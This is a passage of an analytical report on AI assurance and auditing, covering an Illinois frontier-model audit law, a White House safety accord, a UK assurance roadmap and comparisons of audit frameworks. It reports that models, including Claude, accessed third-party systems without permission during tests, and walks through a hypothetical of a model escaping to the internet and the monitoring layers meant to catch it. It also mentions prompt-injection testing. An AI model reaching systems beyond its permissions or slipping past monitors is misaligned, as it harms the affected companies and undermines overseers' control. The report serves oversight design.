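The rules on access are more generous, and let the auditor see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive files on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect real secrets, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a disputed finding a year later. The Act doesn't expressly mention interviews with staff, which are hard to describe as "materials". Without interviews, an auditor might never learn, for example, that the developer had refused the safety team's request for more testing time.

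### What the public sees

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the state's Attorney General. It may make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

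The developer chooses the redactions, and even the Attorney General is entitled only to a redacted report on request. The Act gives the auditor no explicit right to tell readers whether the redactions matter. METR had that right in its October assessment of Anthropic, but an Illinois auditor would have to negotiate for it.

The Attorney General can seek a penalty, which is capped at $1 million the first time a developer violates the Act and at $3 million each time after that. Private citizens can't sue under the Act. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.005 per cent of revenue, whereas the EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent. A bad audit report also doesn't oblige the developer to delay or withdraw a model. Most of the pressure on developers will have to come from customers, investors and insurers who read the report.

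The first audit reports may not contain much, because the duty to have a framework and the duty to hire an auditor both begin in January 2028, a year after the Act takes effect. An auditor who started work in early 2028 would find few records of how the developer had followed its framework.

### Other American laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use much the same definitions and thresholds as the Illinois law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The two older laws require developers to assess their risks, disclose how they manage them and report incidents, according to another law firm, Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Neither has an equivalent of Illinois's annual audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). If a developer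 in California or New York cut its testing from ten days to three, outsiders would probably find out only if the developer admitted it, an employee reported it or the authorities investigated.

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, reports that California enacted two measures on AI auditors in 2026. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register and prohibits anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which legislators could consider in early 2027. These measures could fill the biggest gap in the Illinois law, which requires an audit but has no system for approving auditors. Their value will depend on the entry requirements, because a register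 that accepts every applicant would mainly be a directory of auditors.

Congress could override the Illinois audit before it begins. In June 2026, a client alert from the accountancy firm EY described a proposed federal bill that would require third-party audits of frontier developers and displace state laws on model development for three years. If the Act stays in force, developers may follow a designated federal rule instead, provided that the rule requires independent audits that are at least as strict as the Act's or substantially equivalent. Those audits must cover incident reporting, even though the Illinois audit doesn't have to.

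### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and representatives of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord followed reports from three of the companies that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Anthropic's Claude models had accessed third-party systems without permission on four occasions.

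The accord calls for "four layers of controls and audits" at companies that train and deploy frontier models. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of its text.

| Layer | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from accessing other systems in unintended ways |
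| Internal team | Make sure that the controls and monitoring work and that somebody fixes any problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls and monitoring work as intended |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from everyone above and make sure that somebody fixes any problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no new legal duties but does not rule out later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The chief executive of the audit firm Schellman has also criticised the accord, though he has a commercial interest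 because his firm sells such audits.

Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the board could demand the outside auditors' reports, it could give the accord some force.

### Where a bad finding could stop

Suppose that three weeks before launch, a frontier developer's new model gets onto the internet during a routine test and logs in to another company's server.

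The monitoring software has to detect the login, and an engineer has to recognise it as more than a fault in the test. The engineer tells a manager, who may decide to deal with it after the launch. This is plausible. Basu notes that the New York Times reported, on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

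If the finding gets past the manager, the internal team should make sure someone fixes the weakness. But the team works for the company that wants to launch, and may accept a quick repair that blocks one route to the internet and leaves others open. The outside auditor could catch this by examining the logs and trying the other routes. However, the auditor's task under the accord is to check whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. If the company designed its monitoring to record logins but not block them, the auditor could find that it was operating as intended.

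The board committee is the accord's best feature because it gets reports directly from the operating teams and from both sets of auditors. If each group has a 70 per cent chance of passing on a finding about a login, a finding that had to go through all three in turn would reach the committee only 34 per cent of the time (0.7³). With direct, independent reports, the committee would hear about it from at least one group 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3³). This advantage disappears if all three groups depend on the same monitoring software and it missed the login.

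The committee then has to decide whether to delay the launch or accept the chief executive's assurance that the repair is good enough. The reported terms of the accord don't require it to tell the public, a regulator or the company whose server the model entered, so the finding could stay within the board. From 2028, the finding could come out through the Illinois audit, if the developer broke its own framework in handling the login and the auditor discovered this.

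The accord also covers only the six companies that signed it. *AISN #83*, from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes all six as American, so the accord doesn't cover Chinese developers such as DeepSeek or European ones such as Mistral.

### The British plan to improve assessors

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market. They added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, an average of £1.9 million each. Independent assessors made up a relatively small part of the market. The department thought the total could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down, which would mean growth of about 30 per cent a year for 11 years.

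The roadmap identifies four barriers for assessors: the quality of their services, a shortage of skills, poor access to information about the systems they assess, and too little innovation in methods. The law firm Wiggin (2025) explains that the quality problem is a lack of standard benchmarks for assessors. This can drive good assessors out of business. Suppose a thorough assessment of the billing agent costs £60,000 and a superficial one £10,000, and both produce a report titled "Independent AI Assurance". A customer who can't tell them apart has little reason to insist on the thorough one, and the billing company saves £50,000 by buying the superficial one.

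The department considered three ways of showing quality. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute, compares them in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*. The table also lists their main weaknesses.

| Option | What somebody would check | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | The individual assessor's skills and conduct | A qualified person can still use a poor method |
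| Process certification | The method used to assess AI systems | Experts must first agree on a good method |
| Accreditation | The assessment firm's competence, impartiality and consistency | The standards it depends on are few and narrow |

BABL AI, which sells AI audits, reports in *UK Roadmap Targets Quality, Skills, and Innovation* that the department favoured professional certification or registration in the near term, with the other two options to follow. This order is sensible because a profession can adopt some rules before anyone settles the technical questions. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), professionalisation usually involves training or certification, and sometimes codes of conduct, membership bodies and standard practices. A code of conduct could ban assessors from owning shares in a client, even if experts still disagreed about how to measure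 hidden misalignment.

But an exam for frontier auditors would have to test methods that researchers are still inventing. And an honest, well-trained assessor may have little influence if the head of the firm softens the report to keep the client. Accreditation would address that second problem better than individual certification because it applies to the firm.

The department planned to begin with a consortium of companies, professional bodies and standards organisations. BCS, the professional body for computing, expected the consortium to establish the basics, including a code of ethics and a skills framework, in its first year. The UK government also promised a fund for new assurance methods in eight industrial sectors.

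The government that made these promises left office in 2026, and a notice on the roadmap's web page now attributes the plan to that government. The notice doesn't cancel the plan, but it is unclear whether the new government will carry it out. The clearest progress has come from UKAS, the national accreditation body, which is developing accreditation for firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. This should help customers choose a firm to certify a management system, but not one to test a billing agent by attacking it or to check a frontier developer's risk report.

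### What makes an assessor credible

An assessor needs the skill to find a problem, enough access to see it, and the freedom to report it without losing money. The Illinois law, the White House accord and the UK roadmap address these needs very unevenly.

| Need | Illinois law | White House accord | UK roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Relevant experience, as judged by the developer | No reported test | A skills framework, then certification or registration |
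| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | No reported minimum | Better information sharing |
| Payment | The developer pays, whatever the result | No reported rule | No specific rule reported |
| Conflicts of interest | No financial interest, and disclosure of other conflicts | "Independent", without a reported definition | A code of ethics |
| Publication | A report that the developer may redact | Reports to a board committee | No specific rule reported |

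Payment is the hardest of these to fix while developers choose their own auditors. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, so legislators could add audit costs to that charge and let the state choose the auditor. An emergency management agency would need expert staff to choose well, and developers could fairly object to an auditor they hadn't vetted reading their most valuable secrets. A smaller reform would be a fixed three-year contract that the developer couldn't end because of an unfavourable report. The auditor would still want to win the next contract, but it could be frank for at least the first two years without an immediate threat to its income.

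Defenders of the present system can reply that fear of ruin gives auditors their own reason to be strict, but that fear may not be enough. The Transparency Coalition points out that the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, the energy company brought down by fraud. Arthur Andersen had the same reputation to protect when it approved those accounts. The threat is probably weaker in frontier AI, where a catastrophe may be unlikely in any given year even at a careless developer, so a lenient auditor could collect fees for a long time before anything exposed its mistakes.

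Freedom to publish would be easier to provide. A law could let the auditor add a short statement to the published report on whether the developer refused any access and whether the redactions removed evidence for a main finding. The statement would not need to reveal any trade secrets.

Strict rules on conflicts of interest can also make competent auditors harder to find. The people who know most about frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, and some still own shares. Under the Illinois law, an audit firm must disclose its staff's conflicts, but it isn't clear whether one employee's shares give the whole firm a forbidden financial interest. If they do, a firm might have to turn away the best person for the job or require them to sell their shares. The state could reasonably require anyone who works on the audit to sell, while letting the firm's other employees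 keep their shares.

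## How the frameworks compare

The table compares the frameworks described so far. "Main" marks a framework's chief subjects, and "part" marks a subject it covers less fully.

| Framework | Vulnerabilities | Governance | Maturity | Trust measurement | Strongest evidence required | Who judges | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS | Main | No | No | No | None | Usually the company | When it chooses |
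| ISO/IEC 42001 | Part | Main | No | No | Records that staff follow procedures | A certifier | Yearly |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Part | Main | No | Part | None | The company | When it chooses |
| OWASP and Cloud Security Alliance maturity models | Part | Part | Main | No | None for a quick version, records for a detailed one | Usually the company | When it chooses |
| Carnegie Mellon framework | Part | Part | Main | Part | Data, code and test results | An outsider | At any stage of a project |
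| Public scorecards | Part | Part | No | Main | Company documents and public test results | Researchers and outside experts | Once or twice a year |
| Trustworthy AI Posture | Part | Part | No | Main | Test results and operating records | The company's own software | Continuously |
| AIUC-1 | Main | Part | No | No | Adversarial tests | AIUC and an auditor | Tests quarterly, certificate yearly |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Part | Main | No | No | Test reports and monitoring of real use | Usually the provider | Before release and after major changes |
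| Frontier audits | Main | Main | No | No | Internal records, interviews and tests | Independent auditors | From one-off to continuous |
| Illinois law | Part | Main | No | No | Internal company documents | An auditor the developer hires | Yearly from 2028 |

The evidence column lists the minimum evidence each framework requires. A company that uses OWASP's list may have 30,000 test conversations, but the list does not require any.

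AI assurance seldom combines outside assessment with direct testing of the system. Companies usually run their own tests based on OWASP's lists, while ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers mostly examine records. AIUC-1, the Carnegie Mellon framework and frontier audits combine the two, but the Carnegie Mellon pilots collected no test results, and few auditors can yet examine a frontier developer in depth.

Many of the frameworks also let the company choose its own pass mark, including ISO/IEC 42001, the Posture method, most of the EU AI Act and the Illinois law. AIUC-1, the Carnegie Mellon framework and the public scorecards use criteria written by someone other than the company, so their results are easier to compare between companies.

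The most frequent checks tend to be the narrowest. Software can confirm every hour that a permission is active, but a person has to judge whether staff feel free to stop a release, and most companies won't pay for that more than once a year.

### One claim under five frameworks

Suppose the billing company claims that its customer-service agent does not reveal one customer's data to another. Five of the frameworks would lead an assessor to quite different evidence.

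OWASP's list for language models has at least two relevant entries, on sensitive information disclosure and on weaknesses in document search. Testers could log in as one customer and try to get another's bill by asking for it, by hiding an instruction in an uploaded file, or by wording a search to match the other customer's documents. The log of these attempts would be direct evidence for the claim.

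Data can also reach the wrong customer without an attack. tianpan.co's *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure* (2026), a post on a personal blog, warns that caches, search indexes, memory stores and fine-tuning can each leak data silently. For example, the agent might save its answer to "How much do I owe?" and reuse it when the next customer types the same words. The database permission wouldn't prevent this leak, because the agent wouldn't consult the database the second time. Testers would notice only if they asked the same question from two accounts.

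An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check whether the company had identified leaks as a risk, chosen the permission as a control and approved each change to it. If nobody had listed the cache as a risk, all the records could be in order while the agent went on leaking.

An assessor using OWASP's maturity model, AIMA, would look at every AI team in the company. The assessor might find security tests for 19 of the last 20 releases and give a good score, even though the untested release could be the current version of the billing agent.

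AIUC-1 covers cross-customer data exposure in requirement A005. myctrl.tools' *Prevent cross-customer data exposure*, a third-party copy of the requirement, lists it as mandatory, with a check every 12 months. Typical evidence includes contract terms and a screenshot showing that the database separates records by application ID, or that the code checks the ID before returning anything. The screenshot is evidence of how the control is designed, but not of how it operates in practice.

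The "customers" in A005 also seem to be the businesses that use an agent, rather than the people those businesses serve. A company that sells agents could keep the billing company's data apart from a bank's and still mix up two households that the billing company serves. AIUC's quarterly attacks might catch this, but only if the testers use two household accounts.

Under the Posture method, the company could set up a dummy account that asks every day for another dummy account's bill. This would quickly reveal a gross failure, such as a missing permission, but a year without a leak would support only the claim that leaks occur in fewer than about one in 120 attempts.

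The choice of tests matters even more than their number. In the Copilot example by Lupo and colleagues, one objective is to stop the agent from showing sensitive files to unauthorised users. The branch for that objective passed, although none of its four tests involves a user asking for a file meant for someone else.

The company could use all five frameworks and still miss the cache, because each depends on somebody thinking of it. The cache may also belong to a cloud provider that the company can't inspect. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) give auditors procedures for examining these providers, including how they isolate tenants (the businesses that share their systems). The alliance's companion *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* have auditors verify that significant changes trigger new or updated independent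 assessments. A report on the provider would reduce the doubt about the cache, but the company would still have to test the agent's answers.

### What crosswalks can show

A company that has collected evidence for one framework will want to reuse it for the next. Crosswalks, tables that map one framework's items to another's, help it find where that evidence might apply. *Cross-Tenant or Cross-Workspace Data Leak via Embedded Copilots*, from the security vendor Pillar Security, maps a risk very like the billing company's to items in several documents. The table shows what four of those items would require of the billing company.

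| Item in the crosswalk | What the billing company would have to show |
|---|---|
| OWASP's 2025 LLM list, entries 2 and 8 | Nothing, because the list gives advice |
| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.7.6 on data preparation | Only its reason for excluding the control, which is that it buys a finished model |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) on cybersecurity | Nothing, because the agent probably isn't high-risk |
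| AIUC-1, requirement A005 | Contract terms and proof of isolation, if it wants the certificate |

Only AIUC-1 would require any evidence about this leak, though someone who glanced at the crosswalk could conclude that four frameworks protect customers from it.

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), a NIST report on cybersecurity and privacy, explains why such tables are easy to misread. It defines a concept crosswalk as a mapping that shows that two items are related but not how they are related. Anyone using a crosswalk still has to read both documents to find out whether the items are equivalent, overlap, or only concern the same topic.

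The report also describes more informative kinds of mapping. A supportive mapping records whether one item helps to achieve another, and whether it is an example of the other, an essential part of it or a prerequisite for it. A set-theory mapping records whether one item contains the other, equals it or overlaps it. The mapper must also say whether they compared the items' wording, their meaning or the results of carrying them out.

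Two requirements that are correctly mapped as equivalent may still need different evidence. For example, two frameworks could both require a company to "test for leaks between customers", but one might accept a manager's confirmation in an interview while the other requires logs from an outside tester. The company could use the logs for both frameworks, but the interview only for the first.

Saxton's crosswalk between the NIST framework and Saxton's own AI Adoption Controls Framework avoids some of these problems. Saxton counts 47 of NIST's 72 outcomes as met directly and 25 as met in part, and notes what is missing, such as a control for planned monitoring of the risk management process between audits. These notes make the crosswalk much more useful than a bare list of matches. But "met directly" means only that Saxton's framework has a control for the outcome, not that any company has carried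 it out. Saxton also drafted the mapping with AI assistance and reviewed it the next day, so users should check the matches they rely on.

Crosswalks also go out of date. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping*, which looks for gaps as well as overlaps, covers version 1.0 of the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. The Alliance has since published guidelines for version 1.1, and AIUC-1 changes every quarter. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a list of mappings to its AI framework, marks one as superseded. Some of the listed mappings are by outside organisations. It matters who made a crosswalk, because a company that sells certificates or compliance software benefits if its product appears to cover more.

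### A benchmark of thirteen frameworks

Lupo and colleagues scored frameworks on how well they could support continuous, automated assurance, rather than only matching topics. They searched academic databases and found 20,973 records. After removing 1,904 duplicates, they rejected 18,945 records at the first screening and read the remaining 124 articles in full. They excluded 111 of these, mainly because the articles were about using AI to carry out audits rather than about auditing AI, which left 13 frameworks.

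They scored each framework separately on governance, operations and audit, using a ladder with six levels.

- **0:** The framework defines no process.
- **1:** It provides principles or checklists, with static documents as evidence.
- **2:** It defines risks, controls, roles or stages, but people still collect most of the evidence by hand.
- **3:** It specifies formats or interfaces that let software read some of the evidence.
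- **4:** It specifies reusable profiles, a continuous flow of evidence and automatic checks against thresholds.
- **5:** Organisations can share profiles and results, and AI agents can carry out audits.

The scores came from 22 yes-or-no questions. A framework earned credit only for what it supplied, so telling companies to keep a risk register, for example, earned nothing, but supplying a template for one could count. High scores in one area couldn't make up for low scores in another, and a framework with weak governance or operations could get no more than 2 for audit. The table shows seven of the 13 frameworks, followed by the paper's own proposal.

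| Framework | What it is | Governance | Operations | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapAI | A procedure for assessing conformity with the EU AI Act | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| SMACTR | A five-stage audit process | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ITAF | A general framework for IT audits | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance on managing AI risks | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ALTAI | The EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
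| SAO | A way to record accountability in a form software can read | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Hybrid-DLT | A blockchain-based system for keeping audit logs | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Trustworthy AI Posture | The authors' proposal | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Lupo and colleagues sort the 13 frameworks into three groups. Process-heavy frameworks, such as CapAI, describe how to carry out an audit but rely on documents. Principle-heavy ones, such as ALTAI, set out goals but give no method for deciding whether a system has met them. Technical ones, such as Hybrid-DLT, collect evidence continuously but don't define an acceptable result.

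The groups are less reliable than the scores. The text puts SMACTR in the process-heavy group, but the results table puts it in the principle-heavy one. The text also describes the principle-heavy frameworks as strong on governance, although the only two frameworks that scored 3 for governance are process-heavy. The results table places the paper's own proposal in the technical group, which supposedly lacks governance.

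NIST's framework scores zero for audit even though it has a function called Measure. Suppose the billing company measures a leak rate of one in 5,000. Under the framework, the company would record the rate and decide what to do, but there is no procedure for turning that rate and other results into a verdict. Lupo and colleagues therefore class the audit as only implied. The score is fair under their rules, but it reflects NIST's choice to leave such decisions to each organisation, which could still hire an excellent auditor.

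### How far to trust the benchmark

The same researchers wrote the questions, scored the frameworks and gave their own proposal a 4 in every area. They acknowledge that the ladder could favour their proposal, and point to their strict rules on evidence as a safeguard. Those rules make lenient scoring harder, but they don't show that the questions were the right ones. One of the governance questions asks whether a framework has "Posture Profiles", the name of a component in the researchers' own method.

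A strict outsider might also have scored the proposal lower than 4. Lupo and colleagues specify the format of evidence records and the calculation that combines them, but leave code samples and a working reference version for future work. Nobody has yet shown that the method can run continuously in a real company.

The ladder also makes automation the goal. A careful review by people who interview staff and read internal documents would be unlikely to score above 2 for operations, however many problems it found. METR's evaluators at Anthropic might find a serious weakness that no software was checking for, yet an automated check of a trivial control could score higher. Automation is a reasonable goal for a company with thousands of short-lived agents, which no human team could review one by one, but it is a poor measure of how much an assessor learned about any one agent.

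The choice of frameworks is another limitation. The 13 don't include ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 or OWASP's maturity assessment, though all three were available before the paper appeared in February 2026. The search concentrated on academic publishers, but companies often use frameworks from standards bodies, industry groups and start-ups. The list of 13 includes a framework by Akula and Garibay, but the results table has one by de Boer and colleagues instead.

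The benchmark supports the narrower conclusion that most of the published methods it covered don't specify how to get from raw evidence to an up-to-date verdict. The benchmark would be more convincing if an independent team rescored the frameworks and added those in current use.

### The missing evidence of benefit

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, looked for a different kind of evidence. Their paper, published in July by an organisation called the Digital Trust Council, compares ten instruments, including the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. It rates each as "strong", "partial" or "none" on such matters as impact, measurement, assurance and signals to the market. (The paper says that it uses eight dimensions, but the table has only seven.)

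None of the ten frameworks requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it is supposed to serve. Eight were rated "partial" on impact and two were rated "none". For example, the billing company could meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 even if its agent, which leaks no data, never solves a customer's problem.

Market signals were also weak. Six instruments got "none", and only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss certification scheme, got "strong". The "none" for ISO/IEC 42001 is hard to accept. Its certificates may be a poor guide to product quality, but buyers can see them, and companies already use them to win customers.

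Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that buyers can't tell careful developers from those that merely make the same promises, so careful developers are rewarded too little. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve this, because a company that publishes its weaknesses helps its competitors and anyone who wants to sue it.

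The proposed remedy is independent certification based on outcomes, with several tiers. The lowest tier would rely largely on evidence that responsible companies already collect, and higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence of benefit. This follows medicine, which ranks evidence from expert opinion up to randomised trials and reviews of many studies. Certifiers would examine systems in use, publish comparable results and have no conflict of interest with the AI industry.

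Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that companies lack the means to measure all this. They reply that frontier developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers could standardise and verify. That answers the objection for the lowest tier, but those records mostly concern harm, and the researchers themselves complain that there are no widely accepted measures of benefit.

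Showing that the billing agent is beneficial would require a new study. The company could send 2,000 randomly chosen customers to the agent and another 2,000 to its staff. If 80 per cent of the agent's customers and 76 per cent of the others had their problem solved within a day, the agent would probably be better by that measure, because the difference of 4 percentage points would exceed the margin of error of about 2.6. Such a study is feasible for the billing agent but would be much harder for a hiring tool, because the benefit may take years to appear and people disagree about what it is.

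Another objection is that law would be more legitimate than voluntary certification. The authors accept that law has more authority, but want certification to give buyers information while legislators catch up. They point to a Connecticut law, signed in June 2026, that creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems. The law shows that legislators are interested, but it is too early to tell whether such verification works.

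The remaining objection is that buyers may not care about certificates. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that price, speed and brand often decide a purchase, so they want procurement rules, investors and insurers to take certificates into account. They cite the precedent of SOC 2, which spread because large customers began to insist on it. Those customers wanted protection from security failures they couldn't see themselves. They may be less willing to pay for proof of benefit, since a company that buys a billing agent can count how many calls it saves. Such proof would be most valuable when the people affected, such as job applicants, aren't the buyers.

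Catherine Feldman, a co-author of the paper, founded the Digital Trust Council and leads an international effort to develop certifications for trustworthy AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Catherine Feldman*. The paper endorses no particular scheme, but her work gives her an interest in its claim that certification is the right remedy. That claim deserves more caution than the paper's observation about benefit, which is easy to check against the instruments themselves.

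### Why the two comparisons find different gaps

Only the NIST framework appears in both comparisons. Lupo and colleagues give it a zero for audit, while Papakonstantinou and colleagues rate it "strong" on measurement and on coverage of a system's life cycle. The ratings are compatible, because the framework describes what to measure and when but gives no automatic way of reaching a verdict.

The two teams wanted assurance for different purposes. Lupo and colleagues wanted to help an organisation keep track of many fast-changing agents, so they looked for evidence that software could process. Papakonstantinou and colleagues wanted to help outsiders reward AI systems that do some good, so they looked for verified effects on people. In each case, the authors or their organisation were developing the piece they considered missing.

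Filling one gap wouldn't fill the other. The billing agent could pass its automated leak tests every day while frustrated customers gave up on it and telephoned instead. A trial in March could show that the agent helps customers, but it wouldn't show whether a replacement model installed in April leaked.
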